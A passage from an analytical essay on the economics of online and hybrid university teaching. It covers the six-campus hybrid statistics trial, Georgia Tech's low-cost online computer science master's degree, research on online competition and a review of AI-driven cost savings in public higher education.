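Bowen, Chingos and colleagues (2012), in *Interactive Learning Online at Public Universities*, randomly assigned 605 students at six public campuses in New York and Maryland to one of two versions of introductory statistics. In the ordinary version, 292 students had three or four hours of class a week. In the hybrid version, 313 students had one hour of class a week and did the rest on a web course from Carnegie Mellon University. Half the students came from families earning less than $50,000 a year.

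The web course explains concepts, sets problems, responds to each answer and shows instructors how students are doing. It does not give extra practice to students who get stuck, so it is less adaptive than Mindspark or ALEKS.

| | Ordinary course | Hybrid course |
|---|---|---|
| Students who passed | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Score on a national statistics test | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| Score on shared final-exam questions | 54.7% | 56.7% |
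| Class time per week | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Study outside class per week | 4.0 hours | 4.3 hours |

None of the differences in learning is statistically significant. Hybrid students reached about the same results in roughly a quarter less time, 5.3 hours a week instead of 7 by their own estimates. They rated the course about 11% lower and felt they had learned less.

The trial gives stronger evidence against a large loss of learning than against a small one. On the national test, the margin of error includes a loss of about 1.5 points, compared with an average gain of only 5 points over the whole term. For the pass rate, it includes a fall of about 5 percentage points.

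Differences between instructors could have biased the result against the hybrid. Those teaching it had a median of 5 years' experience, against 20 for the others, and almost all were using the software for the first or second time. Class size could have biased the result in the hybrid's favour. At one campus the hybrid classes had 18 and 28 students, while the ordinary ones had 181 and 227. Only one campus ran a hybrid class of more than 36 students. That class had 99, and hybrid students at that campus scored 12 points higher on the shared exam questions, though only 76 students took them.

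Three community colleges also tried to take part, but problems with their data and with running the trial kept them out of the results. The trial therefore provides no evidence about community colleges, which teach many of the least prepared students.

### Simulating the saving

Bowen and colleagues took actual staff pay for ordinary courses and estimated what the same courses would cost with hybrid staffing three to five years later. They did not measure the cost of the hybrid course itself, because a first attempt costs far more than a course that has run for years.

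At the first university, 809 students took statistics in 13 sections, some taught by professors and others by part-time instructors. In the model, a section costs nearly $20,000 when a professor teaches it and about $3,550 when a part-time instructor does, and the average cost was $202 per student.

In the hybrid version, one professor oversees the whole course and gets credit for teaching two sections. A part-timer handles the administration, also for two sections' pay. Other part-timers each lead a weekly one-hour class of up to 50 students, for half a section's pay:

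*total pay = 2 × professor's rate + 2 × part-time rate + number of classes × ½ × part-time rate*

With 17 classes, the total is $39,890 + $7,104 + $30,192 = $77,186, or $95 per student. The table gives the same calculation for two departments at a second university. It also shows the pay per student in ordinary sections that part-timers already taught.

| Statistics course | Current pay per student | Hybrid | Saving | Ordinary sections taught by part-timers |
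|---|---|---|---|---|
| First university | $202 | $95 | 53% | $101 |
| Second university, one department | $344 | about $148 | 57% | $147 |
| Second university, another department | $244 | about $156 | 36% | $141 |

Most of the projected saving comes from replacing professors with cheaper staff. In all three courses, the hybrid costs about as much as an ordinary section with a part-time instructor, so a department could save a similar amount by giving every section to part-timers, without any software. Unlike that option, the hybrid keeps a professor in charge of the course and needs far less class time, and a trial suggests that students learn about as much.

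The saving also depends on part-timers' low pay. Doubling it would cut the first university's saving from 53% to about 30%.

A third university taught chemistry to 700 students in two large lectures, with teaching assistants leading smaller groups. The hybrid saved much less there because the professor's pay was already spread over hundreds of students. The saving was 19% if the university paid the professor for one lecture course, and 4% if it paid for both.

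### Costs outside the model

The formula covers only pay. It leaves out the software and the cost of building the course, training instructors, renegotiating contracts that limit class sizes, and providing more technical support. Bowen and colleagues write that building such a course makes sense only if a foundation or government pays for it, or many universities share it.

The hybrid also needs 67% to 75% less classroom time, but the model leaves out any saving on buildings. A university can't sell a building just because one course uses it less, but a growing university could avoid putting up another. Universities also can't lay off tenured professors, so they save on pay only as professors retire or enrolment grows. If professors move to small advanced classes instead, students may benefit but the university may save nothing.

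Bowen and colleagues call the simulation "highly speculative" and put the figures in an appendix. They report no campus that made the saving. Two years later, Ithaka S+R, the research organisation that sponsored the trial, still described lower costs as something online technology "can" bring in *Interactive Online Learning on Campus* (2014). Brookings' commentary on the trial, *First Do No Harm*, suggests that colleges could use such savings to hold down tuition, though nothing would oblige them to.

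### Georgia Tech's $7,000 degree

In 2014 Georgia Tech, a highly ranked public university in Atlanta, opened a cheaper online version of its master's degree in computer science, with the course company Udacity and $4 million from the telecoms company AT&T. The online degree cost about $7,000, less than a sixth of the $45,000 that students from other states paid on campus (Goodman, Melkers and Pallais, 2019, *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?*). The diploma does not mention that the student studied online.

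The gap is narrower for Georgia residents, who pay less on campus. These are the costs of 30 credits, assuming ten three-credit courses, at the per-credit rates for autumn 2026 published by Georgia Tech (2026):

| Student | Online tuition | Campus tuition | Online as a share of campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia resident | $6,810 | $18,210 | 37% |
| From another US state | $7,080 | $40,230 | 18% |
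| From abroad | $7,440 | $41,370 | 18% |

Online students who take one course a term also pay $212 in fees each term, or $2,120 over ten terms. In autumn 2023 the rate was $180 a credit plus a $107 fee, according to Georgia Tech's *Online Master of Science in Computer Science (OMSCS) Tuition and Fees* (2023). For an out-of-state student taking one course at a time, the price of the whole degree has risen from about $6,500 to $9,200, or 42%, in three years.

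The programme began with 380 students in January 2014. Georgia Tech says enrolment had risen by nearly 3,000% by 2023, which implies more than 11,000 students. Its *2024 OMSCS Annual Report* (2024) records over 10,000 graduates in the programme's first decade.

### How the degree covers its costs

The savings in the six-campus study were simulated, but Georgia Tech's programme covered its costs at the low price. It had net revenue of about $2 million in 2015, and by autumn 2016 it had repaid the computer science department's initial investment.

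Georgia Tech's roughly 30 online courses each cost about $300,000 to produce at first, and later less than $200,000. The university could afford this because each course has so many students. It pays a professor $20,000 for creating a course and $10,000 each time they teach it, and has one teaching assistant for about every 50 students. A university that spent $300,000 building its own statistics course would need three and a half terms of the largest simulated saving, about $86,000 a term, to recover the cost.

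Suppose 500 students take a course each time, the university runs it ten times before remaking it, and an assistant earns $5,000 a term. The enrolment, the number of runs and the assistant's pay are invented for illustration. The cost per student would be:

| | Per student, per course |
|---|---|
| Professor's teaching fee | $20 |
| Producing the course for $200,000 | $40 |
| Teaching assistant | $100 |
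| Total | $160 |
| Original tuition | about $700 |

The rest of the tuition has to cover admissions, exam monitoring, the online platform and the university's other costs. Doubling the enrolment would halve the figures in the first two rows, but each assistant would still support only 50 students.

An AI tutor could therefore cut the cost of teaching further by doing some of the assistants' work, and Georgia Tech tried one early. Ashok Goel, a professor of computer science, built a virtual assistant called Jill with technology from IBM's Watson. It regularly answered questions in his artificial intelligence course, and students learned only late in the term that it was a program.

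The degree's low price came from recorded lectures, very large classes and inexpensive assistants, none of which depended on AI. Jill was used in Goel's course, while human assistants staffed the programme as a whole. Goodman and colleagues mention Jill in a footnote and report no saving from it.

### Students who would not otherwise have enrolled

The degree reached people the campus programme did not. The average online applicant was 34, American and employed, while the average campus applicant was 24 and from abroad. Fewer than 0.2% of nearly 18,000 applicants applied to both programmes.

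Goodman and colleagues used an accidental cut-off in the first round of admissions to test whether these students would have studied elsewhere. The admissions officer read applications in order of undergraduate grades and stopped after making about 500 immediate offers, at a grade average of 3.26 out of 4. Applicants did not know about the cut-off, so those just above and just below it should have differed only in their chance of a place.

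Applicants just above the line were about 20 percentage points more likely to receive an offer by 2016 and to enrol in the online degree, but no less likely to enrol in another programme. Only 18% of those just below the line studied for a degree elsewhere. Nearly all the extra students were therefore new to graduate education, although up to about a fifth of them may have given up another programme, given the margin of error in the main estimate. The result applies to one group of applicants with grades near 3.26.

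In a survey with a 38% response rate, 69% of respondents said that not having to commute or move was extremely important in attracting them, while 53% said the same of the price.

Georgia Tech's online degree is much cheaper than its campus one, but it has probably raised total spending on education. Few of its students were going to pay for a campus degree, so the $7,000 each of them paid was new spending. Goodman and colleagues estimate that the programme would increase the number of Americans earning a master's degree in computer science each year by about 7%.

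The evidence on quality is encouraging but incomplete. Georgia Tech graded final exams without telling the markers which students were online, and the online students did slightly better. Nobody tested the students beforehand, so the online group may have known more at the start. Of the online students who began in 2014, 62% were still enrolled two years later. However, these were experienced graduates, and Goodman and colleagues cite several studies in which students learned less online, especially weaker students at community colleges.

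### Whether online competition lowers prices

A cheap degree could still help students elsewhere if it forced other colleges to lower their prices. In 2015 the economists David Deming, Claudia Goldin, Lawrence Katz and Noam Yuchtman reported that American colleges with a larger share of online students charged lower tuition. The inflation-adjusted price of full-time online undergraduate study also fell between 2006 and 2013.

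This shows that online study became cheaper, but not that competition made other colleges cheaper. Online teaching was concentrated in large for-profit chains and less selective public colleges, which may have differed from other colleges in many ways.

Deming later studied competition more directly with Michael Lovenheim and Richard Patterson. They used a 2006 change in federal rules that allowed online colleges to expand, and compared areas with many local colleges to areas with few. Where students had previously had little choice, local colleges lost enrolment, mostly at less selective private ones. Public colleges spent more per student on teaching, which may have improved their courses.

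Other well-known universities have since offered cheaper online degrees. The University of Illinois began an online MBA in 2016 for about $22,000, a third of the campus price. The discount is large but much smaller than Georgia Tech's, and the campus degree keeps its price.

### One AI study with a price per student

Tzanoulinou, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cost Reduction in Public Higher Education*, conclude that AI has "significant potential" to make public universities more efficient. They searched two research databases in September 2025 for studies with evidence on costs or efficiency, and 21 met their criteria. Going by their summaries, only one of those studies reports what it costs to teach a student.

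A few other studies measure outcomes related to cost. A program at a Mexican university cut the time needed to assign students to placements from five days to 90 minutes, which saves staff time, though the review doesn't give the savings in money. Another study used machine learning to redistribute scholarships and raised the share of applicants who enrolled, which brings in revenue but doesn't reduce the cost of teaching.

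For most of the remaining studies, Tzanoulinou and colleagues infer savings from other results. One survey of 768 students in three Arab countries linked the use of generative AI to better achievement, and they reason that universities could get better results without hiring more tutors. The most relevant study is a Nigerian trial that randomly assigned 124 researchers to 64 hours of English training, either with an AI program or in workshops led by people. The AI group did better at the end of the training and three months later. That could make the program good value, but the review gives no price for either version. None of the review's four studies from 2025 reports a measured saving from an AI tutor.

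The study with real costs is by Cung and colleagues and dates from 2019, before AI tutors that converse with students. It compared two versions of a remedial maths course taught with ALEKS, the program that Saga later combined with human tutors. One was entirely online and the other blended the software with classes. For 480 students, the costs were:

| | Online | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per student | $53 | $124 |
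| Cost per student who passed | $142 | $186 |
| Implied pass rate | 37% | 67% |
| Implied number of passes | 179 | 320 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the pass rates, which are not in the review's summary. The online course looks better on both cost measures. Tzanoulinou and colleagues cite it in their discussion as evidence that tutoring software lowers costs "without compromising learning outcomes", but their results section reports that online students did worse.

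The blended course cost $34,080 more and produced about 141 more passes, or roughly $240 for each extra student who passed. Choosing the online version to save $44 per pass would therefore mean about 141 fewer students passing. The $142 would be the full cost of a pass only if students who failed retook the course until they passed, and some would leave college instead. Students were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference in pass rates may reflect who chose each version.
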